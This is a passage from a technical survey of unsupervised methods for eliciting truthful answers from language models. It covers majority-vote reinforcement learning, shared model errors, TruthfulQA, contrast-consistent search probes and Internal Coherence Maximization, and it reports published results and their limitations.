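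In practice, a large majority may still be a good sign that an answer is correct. If we know that a model is right on 95% of the questions where nine samples in ten agree, then a 90% majority deserves some trust. But we can only know this from questions with gold labels, or from some other outside reason to think that the model is right more often when it is more confident. This outside evidence supplies the initial reliability that Lewis required of witnesses.

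Checking the majority answers to 100 randomly chosen questions against gold labels would estimate the share of all majority answers that are false to within about 10 percentage points. It would not show which of the unchecked answers are false.

Contradictions between the majority answers to related questions can expose some false majority answers, but not those that are consistent with each other, like the two false claims about bats.

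### How rewarding the majority sharpens a model

So far we have assumed a fixed model, but training on the majority answer changes the distribution from which the next votes are drawn. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this change for the method that rewards each sample for matching the majority answer.

Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer before an update and $p'$ its probability afterwards. The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for anything else, so the expected reward is $p'$. The training objective is this expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, equal to $b$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence. He et al. use the model just before the update as the reference.

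There is nothing to gain from changing the relative probabilities of the other answers, because that would add to the penalty without adding to the reward. The same goes for different ways of reaching the majority answer. The best update therefore maximises

$$p' - b\left[p' \ln\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p'$ to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{b}$$

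In other words, the update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/b}$. Solving for $p'$ gives the form that He and colleagues use:

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/b}}{p\,e^{1/b} + 1 - p}$$

A model might give a wrong answer with probability 0.40, the correct answer with probability 0.35, and other answers the rest of the time. With $b = 1$, each full update multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 2.72.

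| Updates | Majority answer (wrong) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

If the correct answer had started at 0.40 instead, it would have risen in the same way. The effect of this sharpening on accuracy depends on which answer leads at the start. A smaller $b$ makes sharpening faster. With $b = 0.1$, one full update raises the leading answer's probability from 0.40 to above 0.999.

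Sharpening also makes agreement less informative. Before training, a model's answers might nearly all agree on questions it gets right and vary on those it gets wrong. After enough updates, they nearly all agree on every question, so a large majority no longer indicates that the answer is right.

The result depends on resetting the reference model. If the penalty always measures the distance from the original model, the same majority answer always leads to the same optimum. In the example the probability would rise to 0.64 and stay there. *SIMIT* (2026) similarly proves that repeated exact optimisation with a fixed penalty coefficient changes nothing after the first update.

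### Testing the convergence theorem

Under He and colleagues' theorem, the probability $p$ of the initial majority answer converges to 1, and the remaining gap, $1 - p$, shrinks geometrically with rate $e^{-1/b}$, or about 0.37 when $b = 1$. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability strictly increases at every update.

Those assumptions are too weak for the conclusion. Suppose the probability goes from 0.40 to 0.45, then 0.475, then 0.4875, with each increase half the size of the last. It increases at every update, and the same answer can stay in the lead throughout, but the limit is 0.5.

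The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}$ of the distance from $p$ to the optimum $p'$. This assumption excludes the counterexample, in which the fraction shrinks towards zero, and ensures that the limit is 1.

The stated rate needs more still. If every update covers a fraction $\eta$ of the distance, the gap eventually shrinks by a factor of

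$$1 - \eta\left(1 - e^{-1/b}\right)$$

per update. This equals $e^{-1/b}$ only when $\eta = 1$, as the appendix acknowledges. With $b = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is about 0.94. Reducing a small gap tenfold then takes about 35 updates instead of two or three.

Even with full updates, the gap shrinks more slowly at first. In the worked example it goes from 0.60 to 0.36, a factor of 0.59. The appendix treats the final rate as an upper limit on this factor at every step, but it is a lower limit. The proof is easy to repair because $p$ never falls below its starting value, which is enough to keep the factor below a constant less than 1.

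The assumption of a stable majority is harder to defend. He and colleagues argue that with enough samples, the majority answer is the model's most probable answer, and that rewarding it keeps it the most probable. They tested this on four maths problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 samples per update. The majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 updates. But ordinary training uses far fewer samples, and He and colleagues use eight by default.

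A vote with few samples often picks the less probable answer. If two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the less probable one wins a vote of nine samples 38% of the time. A full update with $b = 1$ would then raise its probability from 0.45 to 0.69, making it the more likely winner of the next vote. Smaller updates make such a reversal less likely, since one unlucky vote then changes the probabilities only a little. *SIMIT* also bounds the probability that the most probable answer ever changes during training, and shows that a sufficiently concentrated majority is likely to persist.

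Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derived the probability that the runner-up ends up as the answer the model always gives. Let $g$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the two leading probabilities at the start, and let $\eta$ now stand for the size of a training step. When the gap and the steps are small, and training can adjust the score of each answer separately, the runner-up wins with probability of about

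$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{g}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. If the two answers start exactly tied, each has an even chance of winning. In one simulated example with eight samples per vote, the initial runner-up won 30% of the runs. By the formula, quartering the step size would reduce this to about 15%. Treating the majority as stable is therefore a good approximation when one answer has a clear lead or the steps are very small. When two answers start close together, chance can decide whether training entrenches the true or the false one.

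In a real network, training cannot adjust each answer's score separately, because all the scores depend on the same parameters. Hwang and colleagues show that lowering the scores of the less popular answers can also lower the score of one of the two leading answers more than the other's. The answer that starts slightly ahead may then lose even when the noise in the votes averages out. In their experiments, a version of the formula that left out this effect fitted the outcomes only if they multiplied the step size by 12 to 40.

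### Questions that share parameters

Wang and colleagues' decomposition and He and colleagues' theorem treat each question separately. This matters little for the decomposition, which describes a model's votes at one moment and can be reapplied after each update. But training on other questions can change which answer to a question is most probable, and therefore $B$, without any new votes on that question.

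The difference matters more for the sharpening theorem. In the example with the wrong answer at 0.40 and the correct answer at 0.35, training on other questions might teach the model a better method and make the correct answer more probable than the wrong one before the next vote. Sharpening would then favour the correct answer. Training on other questions could just as well spread a bad method and overturn a correct majority. He and colleagues observed the model's answers to some problems change from wrong to right while it trained on other problems whose rewarded answers were mostly wrong. A theory that treats each question in isolation cannot explain this.

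If the false majorities on different questions follow a shared pattern, each update can strengthen many of them at once. However, Wilson's measurements suggest that their effects on the parameters are often unrelated.

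## Wrong answers that models share and repeat

With more samples, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which a model's most common answer is correct. That share varies widely between models. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 answers to each of 128 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The most common answer was wrong on between 3.9% and 75.8% of the problems, depending on the model.

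Measurements like this come from models that have had no consistency training. They can show which errors a model has before such training, but not whether the training would strengthen or remove them.

### Imitative falsehoods

GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643. Lin and colleagues contrast this kind of mistake with the arthritis myth. The model got the multiplication wrong because it had not learned the patterns in its training text well enough, so a better model should make fewer such mistakes. The arthritis answer is an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is probable given the training text because people often write it. A model that predicts the text better should give such answers more often.

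Lin, Hilton and Evans designed TruthfulQA to bring out imitative falsehoods. They tested draft questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model. The best model they evaluated was truthful on 58% of the full set, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Because they chose the questions this way, the 58% does not estimate how often models repeat myths in ordinary use.

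Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered with an explanation of what a mirror is, while the largest answered with a prediction of seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception.

These results are out of date. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update from the test's creators, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a version with two answer options. Larger models no longer did worse, even before post-training, in which developers teach a text-predicting model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Post-trained models also scored substantially higher than equally capable models that had not been post-trained.

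Scores on the multiple-choice versions need some caution, however. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the questions hidden. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of each other, so picking the odd one out worked well. The two-option version removes that clue but leaves others. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit from September 2026, describes a classifier that picks out true answers with 68.9% accuracy using only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and how much it hedges. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

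Removing the most revealing pairs leaves 476 of the 790 and lowers the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%, close to guessing. The ranking of 14 models stays largely the same, which suggests that the flaw inflates scores more than it distorts comparisons. The flaw also doesn't affect the 58% and 94% figures, because those answers were written without options to choose from and graded by people.

### Voting where nothing can check the answer

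Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether voting makes answers more truthful when there is no proof checker or other outside test. They used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and four sets of yes-or-no questions. BoolQ covers general facts, Com2Sense asks whether a scenario makes sense, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions. The fourth set, which they wrote themselves, asks for forecasts of events that happened after the models' training data ended. (The paper's abstract counts five benchmarks. The study also used two sets of maths problems to examine errors.)

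Each model answered each question 25 times, so a vote cost 25 times as much as a single answer. These are the average accuracies across models at temperature 1.0:

| Question set | Questions | Single answer | Majority vote | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 72% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35 | 20% | 19% | 16% | 19% |
| Forecasts | 100 | 51% | 50% | 51% | 50% |
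| Com2Sense (four models) | 100 | 64% | 46% | 46% | 50% |

No method brought a consistent gain, not even pooling all five models for 125 votes per question. The largest improvement from a simple majority vote was on BoolQ, where one model rose from 74.0% to 79.9%. With only 100 questions, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a later version for the ICML conference, concludes a little more cautiously that polling "usually" does not make answers more truthful.

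If the models predict future events no better than chance, a vote will be right about half the time whether or not their errors are related, so the forecasts provide little evidence about shared mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam is more informative because it includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed, which favours questions with tempting wrong answers. The five models in this study were not used to select the questions, yet they also scored far below 50%. This suggests that they chose many of the same tempting wrong answers, although 35 questions is a small sample.

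The fall in accuracy on Com2Sense looks too large to be a real effect of voting. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 62.5% on single answers and 38.9% on majority votes. For both figures to be right, at least about 39% of its samples must have been correct, on average, on the questions where the vote was wrong. Votes that close would often have a different winner in a new set of samples, but changing the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the winner in only 1.5% of Com2Sense cases. Much of the fall may come from how the study counted votes. For instance, it left out replies that its software could not read and counted ties as "false".

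### Confidence and surprising popularity

Asking each voter to rate its confidence and giving confident votes more weight made little difference on most of the question sets and lowered accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam. The weighting was meant to favor any voters that had the right answer when the majority was wrong. But the models' stated confidence increased faster than their accuracy, so the weighting often gave extra influence to wrong answers.

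In 2017, Drazen Prelec and colleagues proposed a cleverer method, the surprisingly popular algorithm. Each voter answers the question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 80% of voters say "yes" and expect 95% of people to agree with them. The other 20% know the answer. They also know that the mistake is common, so they expect 80% to say "yes". The average prediction is

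$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.92$$

The actual share is 80%, so "yes" is less popular than predicted. "No" gets 20% of the votes but was predicted to get 8%, so the method correctly selects it. It works here because the informed minority knows the truth and expects the majority to be wrong.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues applied the method to language models by asking them what percentage of language models would answer "yes". On Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the method's answer was right 80% of the time. In an appendix, they instead report that the method brought large gains on this benchmark, but the results for individual models range from 8% to 29%, much the same as simple voting. Always choosing the opposite answer would not work in general, because it would lower average accuracy on BoolQ from 74% to 26%.

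Samples from a single model are unlikely to contain the informed minority that the method needs. They all come from the same distribution, so the samples that happen to be correct reflect no special knowledge of why the others are wrong. A group of different models could include such a minority, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rarely found one.

The models' predicted vote shares nevertheless closely followed the actual shares, while their confidence followed accuracy only weakly. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that models are better at predicting what other models will answer than at identifying the truth. If models tend to agree, a model can predict the vote well by assuming that the others will answer as it does, so good predictions may not require any special insight into other models.

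### Mistakes that different models have in common

Any two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same, so questions with many possible answers are a better test of whether models converge on one mistake. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of wrong answers, depending on the model. When several models got a problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Wrong answers to the AIME problems varied more, and the most common one made up 20% to 63% of them.

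*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on multiple-choice law questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%, but identifying the best model requires gold labels, and the vote may still have been better than a typical model.

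Models may agree on wrong answers partly because they have read the same myths, but shared factual knowledge cannot explain all of the agreement. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested this by showing models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and telling them to choose A, B, C or D for each. There were no correct answers, but the choices of some pairs of models still had a correlation as high as 0.35. The researchers attribute the agreement that shared knowledge cannot explain to shared inductive biases. Overlapping training text could also contribute, since it might teach models similar habits in responding to meaningless characters.

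Tan and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite. They looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, giving the same wrong answer in every sample. The larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of those questions.

Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. The 53% and 87% figures cover only models that were already wrong. Tan and colleagues included every question on which Qwen consistently erred, even if Llama got it right, and counted a match only if Llama repeated the same error every time. Both findings could be true of the same pair of models, which may often agree when both are wrong, while one may also be right on many questions that the other consistently gets wrong. A second model would help with those questions if there were some way to tell which model to trust.

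### Errors that survive resampling

Larger models make fewer mistakes, mainly because they make fewer that vary between samples. Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. As the models grew, inconsistent errors became much less common, while self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of the remaining errors. Training a model to agree across samples would penalise them little or not at all.

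These errors are also difficult to detect. Tan and colleagues compared detectors by a score called AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama3.1-8B on science questions, the scores were:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
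| The model's own judgement of whether the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies between samples) | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on gold labels | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because the samples all have the same meaning and there is no variation to detect, while correct answers sometimes do vary. The drop in the probe's score is more informative, because the probe reads the model's activations and doesn't depend on variation between samples. It suggests that self-consistent errors look more like correct answers inside the model too.

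Tan and colleagues partly made up for this with a second model. They ran Llama's answers through Qwen2.5-14B, trained another probe on Qwen's activations, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Both probes were trained on gold labels, so the improvement was not due solely to agreement between models.

Post-training may add to the problem. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the wrong greedy answers that models gave with near certainty, defined as a geometric mean token probability of at least 0.95. Across 22,267 factual questions, five models each gave between 38 and 104 such answers before post-training and between 560 and 2,061 afterwards. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but when they gave three of the post-trained models the same kind of bare prompt as the originals, the counts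 were still 4 to 14 times higher than before post-training.

They then drew ten new samples for each of these errors, and in the post-trained models, 68.4% of the errors recurred as the same false answer. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and only from the smallest set of tokens that together had at least 90% of the probability, which excluded most unlikely tokens. Under those settings, a token with an original probability above about 0.83 is certain to be chosen. Most tokens in such confident answers probably exceed that level, so the definition of this class of errors makes a high rate of recurrence likely.

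In one post-trained Llama model, a vote of ten samples removed only 6.8% of the near-certain errors. These errors made up about 5% to 16% of all wrong answers from the five post-trained models, but they are the ones an agreement check is least likely to catch.

Huang and colleagues' results are compatible with the improvement on TruthfulQA, which tests well-known misconceptions. The near-certain errors were most common on relatively obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Few people hold any belief about such subjects, so a model can repeat a falsehood very consistently without having copied it from a popular myth.

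### One false rule or many

Why a large model favours a particular wrong answer is hard to determine, because nobody controls all of its training data. Krestnikov avoided this difficulty by training small models on contradictory maths solutions. The largest model in the main comparison favoured correct solutions over scattered errors, but not over errors that followed one false rule. Scattered errors were unrelated from one problem to the next; one might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11, for example. A false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, applied to every problem of its type.

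Larger models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, showed a similar contrast. The models also preferred false solutions more often when the false rule was more common in the training text. When 60% of the solutions used the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs.

The correct rule might do better when several false rules compete, since no single false rule would be as common. Krestnikov tested this with models of 3.5 million parameters, assigning one of several false rules to each problem at random. Half of the solutions were still correct.

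| Number of false rules | Correct solution preferred to one sampled false solution | Share of probability on the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

The correct solution won many more of the one-to-one comparisons, but its share of the total probability did not rise. An earlier version of the paper took the one-to-one results as evidence that competition between false rules favours the truth. Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim. With two false rules, a model that merely copies the frequencies in its training text gives the correct solution 50% and each false one 25%. The correct solution then wins every comparison, although the model has no preference for the truth. (Krestnikov attributes part of the decline beyond two rules to the measure itself, which picks up more of the model's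 general uncertainty as the number of false solutions grows.)

Because the false answers are split this way, a majority vote can be right even if the model gives most of its probability to falsehoods. With ten rules, an average of about 8.5 different false solutions shared 61.3% of the probability, or roughly 7% each, so the correct solution, with 38.7%, would usually win. With a single false rule, the false solution had 52.1% and would tend to win.

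The larger models' greedy answers fit this explanation. With 86 million parameters, models trained on scattered errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for models trained on one false rule.

False answers can compete with correct ones even if they don't all follow the same rule, as long as the model can predict which false answer will appear. In another experiment, Krestnikov used a digit visible in each problem to choose its false answer from a table. A model with 474 million parameters put 43.4% of its probability on the correct answer, compared with 54.9% when the false answers were chosen at random. It still preferred the correct answer to the false one from the table by about 65 to 35. The lower share might reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic rather than a preference for the false answers.

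It is not clear which false rules survive. One rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the later steps correct. It was less probable than the truth, which had 55.6% of the probability in a model with 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has not tested an explanation for this exception.

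## Experiments that search for truth by consistency alone

Many sets of false answers are as consistent as the truth, but a search for consistent answers might still find the truth in practice. Some researchers have tested this by training probes on a model's activations, and others by searching for labels that are consistent with each other and then training the model on them. The strictest of these experiments use gold labels only to score the results.

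### Contrast-consistent search in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six language models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They turned every task into a choice between two answers and balanced the data so that each answer was right about half the time. For comparison, they asked the models directly, without giving examples (zero-shot prompting). They calibrated these direct answers by moving the threshold until each model chose both answers equally often.

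They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. For the other five, the average accuracies were:

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
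| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average gain was 4 percentage points, but it would have been about 2 without T5. Probes trained on gold labels did much better than CCS, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS did not extract.

Burns and colleagues then began each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, to induce the models to give wrong answers too. The bad examples had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed accurate on the same model, at 83.8%. This was the most encouraging result, because the probe recovered correct answers that the model had stopped giving, although it comes from a single model.

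In four of the ten datasets, a "true" statement was one that named the right sentiment or topic for a piece of text. A probe can do well on these by detecting, for example, whether the word "positive" suits a film review, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how it would classify a popular myth.

### Planting a rival feature

Farquhar and colleagues gave the prompts features that had nothing to do with the right answer, then checked which feature the probes had learned. They trained 50 probes in each setting, changing only the random starting values. Their main results come from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

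They first added one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt about a film review. CCS had classified the reviews accurately with ordinary prompts, but with the extra words its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. A substantial number of the probes identified the extra word with 100% accuracy.

A probe that detected only "Banana" would have a high CCS loss, because both texts in a pair end in the same word and would get the same score. To reach a low loss, the probe has to respond to a combination of the final word and the "positive" or "negative" label. It might give high scores to "positive" texts ending in "Shed" and "negative" texts ending in "Banana", and low scores to the other two kinds. Chinchilla's activations evidently represented some such combination clearly enough for a linear probe to find it.

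The next test was more realistic. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, positive or negative, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment of the review. They may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs, however, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe would behave the same way if it only checked whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's opinion.

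They then left the opinion unstated. The task was to choose the topic of a short text. The prompt gave examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company, then left her answer to the final question blank. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. The remaining probes mostly gave the correct topic, though they differed from the others only in their starting values.

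In their last test, Farquhar and colleagues planted no distracting feature and compared three reasonable prompts for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Accuracy was poor with a plain prompt and better with the two that included an instruction to take questions literally and avoid common myths, one of which said that a Professor Smith had received this instruction. They argue that such wording shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. One could reply that the instruction makes it clearer that the question is about the facts and not about what people usually say, though a user would still have to know which prompt to trust.

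The effects varied between models. In T5-FLAN-XXL, which developers had trained to follow instructions, the probes reliably matched Alice's opinion only after several repetitions of it, and the anti-capitalist prompt did not lower accuracy. In Chinchilla, when the researchers added "Banana" and "Shed" to the topic task, CCS still found the correct topic in some runs but found the random word in others.

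### What the consistency loss contributes

Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with two standard methods that don't use its loss. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means sorts data into clusters. They applied both to the difference between the activations for the two texts in each pair. Both methods performed about as well as CCS on ordinary prompts, with less variation between runs. Both also learned the random words and Alice's stated opinion, but mostly did not learn the implied opinion. By one calculation from Burns and colleagues' original results, PCA was 97–98% as effective as CCS.

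This suggests that the consistency loss contributes little to the results. The idea of consistency may still matter, because taking the difference between a "Yes" text and a "No" text removes whatever the two have in common. PCA then finds the largest of the remaining differences, which may or may not be truth.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on each of the two terms of the CCS loss separately, using five datasets where CCS worked well with Llama-2-7b. The term that requires the two probabilities to add up to 1 gave average accuracies of 60–70%. The term that rewards confident answers gave 81–100%.

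Schouten and Bloem stopped the probe from answering 0.5 to everything without using the confidence term, but accuracy did not recover, so the term must do more than prevent that solution. They found that the term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Truth is often one of these directions, partly because the researchers built the pairs to differ in truth.

Schouten and Bloem also found a case where the competing feature had not been added deliberately. The COPA dataset asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the choices are that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. CCS averaged 59% on this dataset. Their own method ranks all the directions that are consistent across the pairs, and its top-ranked direction was also close to chance. The examples with the most extreme scores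 showed that this direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The second-ranked direction picked the correct answer 70% of the time.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can easily predict each label from the others. Each example is a claim, such as a proposed answer to a question, and its label is "true" or "false".

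To score a set of labels $D$, ICM hides one label at a time, puts the other labelled examples in the prompt, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. Adding up the logarithms gives the mutual predictability of the set:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

If the model gives each of 100 hidden labels a probability of 0.9, the score is −10.5, compared with −51.1 if each probability is 0.6. Labels that follow one recognisable idea, such as whether a calculation is correct, should therefore score higher than arbitrary labels.

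Giving every example the same label could score higher still, at −1.0 if each hidden label gets a probability of 0.99. ICM therefore counts the contradictions $\mathcal{I}(D)$ among the labels and subtracts them:

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50. The rules for spotting contradictions are simple. Two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be true, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B is not better than A. The maths rule excludes labelling every answer true but still allows labelling every answer false. The comparison rule excludes both, because exactly one of the two claims must be true.

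There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Choose eight examples and label them at random.
2. Choose another example, favouring those that share a rule with examples already in the set. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the permitted labels for the two examples involved and keep the pair with the highest score.
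4. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$, keep it with a probability that depends on the size of the drop and shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2, sometimes choosing an example that already has a label so as to correct earlier mistakes.

Accepting some bad changes helps the search escape from a poor start. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by one point has a 90% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 46% chance after 1,000 steps. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, final accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

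### ICM's results

ICM's developers compared its labels with human labels, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters for the maths task (GSM8K) and 70 billion for the others. In the first three tasks, they fine-tuned the models on each set of labels and measured accuracy on new examples. In the fourth, they put the labelled examples in the prompt instead.

| Task | Zero-shot | CCS | ICM | Labels from outside |
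|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) |
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) |
| Alpaca: which reply is better? | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person per example) |
| Blog posts: which author is a man? | 65% | – | 79.7% | 80.5% (gold) |

ICM nearly matched gold labels on three tasks and beat ordinary human labels on Alpaca. In the task of identifying the male author, people were right only 60% of the time, so ICM brought out an ability there that human labels would not have.

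In a larger trial, the developers used a version of ICM and a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train a chat assistant. A separate reward model rated this assistant about as highly as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels. The ICM assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

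ICM's developers tested it on a task designed to be impossible for it. They imagined someone who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked for the better poem in each pair without stating this preference. ICM did no better than guessing. Labels based on whether a poem mentions the sun would have been perfectly consistent, but they had no connection with the model's concept of a good poem.

Without consistency rules, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every example the same label. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, where removing the rules made the results only moderately worse.

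The developers also added random errors to gold labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's labels. ICM's labels worked substantially better in prompts than these corrupted gold labels. The developers suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the remaining mistakes in ICM's labels probably follow that understanding too, which would make them consistent with each other and hard to catch by adding more consistency rules.

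### Leaks, failed reproductions and simpler methods

The TruthfulQA result used some outside evidence. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that ICM's consistency rule for this dataset came from the gold labels. The rule required answers to the same question to share a label exactly when their gold labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that is not the seat of a national government, and its false answers include London, Rome and Moscow. Once the model labels London false, the rule makes it label the other two false as well. The rule may have contributed somewhat to the 90.9%, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gain, since the method still did fairly well without it.

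Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires gold labels.

Further experiments tested which parts of ICM were necessary. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many gold labels. Random labels contain no information about which answers are true, so this part of the gain must come from showing the model what the task looks like. The prompts in the original ICM experiments ended in a stray space. Removing it raised zero-shot accuracy a little and accuracy with random labels by more.

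One method fed the model's answers back into its prompt as new examples and made them consistent after each round. It recovered 83–100% of the gap without calculating mutual predictability, although repeated labelling may increase that score indirectly.

The near-tie with gold labels did not last when the training set grew from 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Fine-tuning on gold labels gained about 10 percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing and some collapsed to 50–55%. A plausible explanation is that large amounts of gold data teach the model something new, while these methods can only bring out what it already represents. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at the larger size.

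There is some direct evidence that coherence can indicate truth. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest solutions and convincing but wrong ones to groups of about five related maths problems. The judge, a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. But scoring solutions together raised the probabilities of the honest ones more, and this increase distinguished honest from deceptive solutions better than the individual probabilities did. However, the researchers had not asked GPT-5 to make its false solutions consistent with one another, and a coherent set of false solutions might have passed this test.

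Qiu and colleagues also used coherence to improve the answers of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy on 100 maths problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The average of each run's best round was 45.9%, but again, only someone with gold labels could pick those rounds. Some runs collapsed in early trials, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the search settling on coherent but poor answers. They reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original prompt.

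### Three harder conditions

Most of these tests are easier than real use would be, because truth is usually a prominent feature, about half of the claims are true, and every question has an answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets that lack these advantages.

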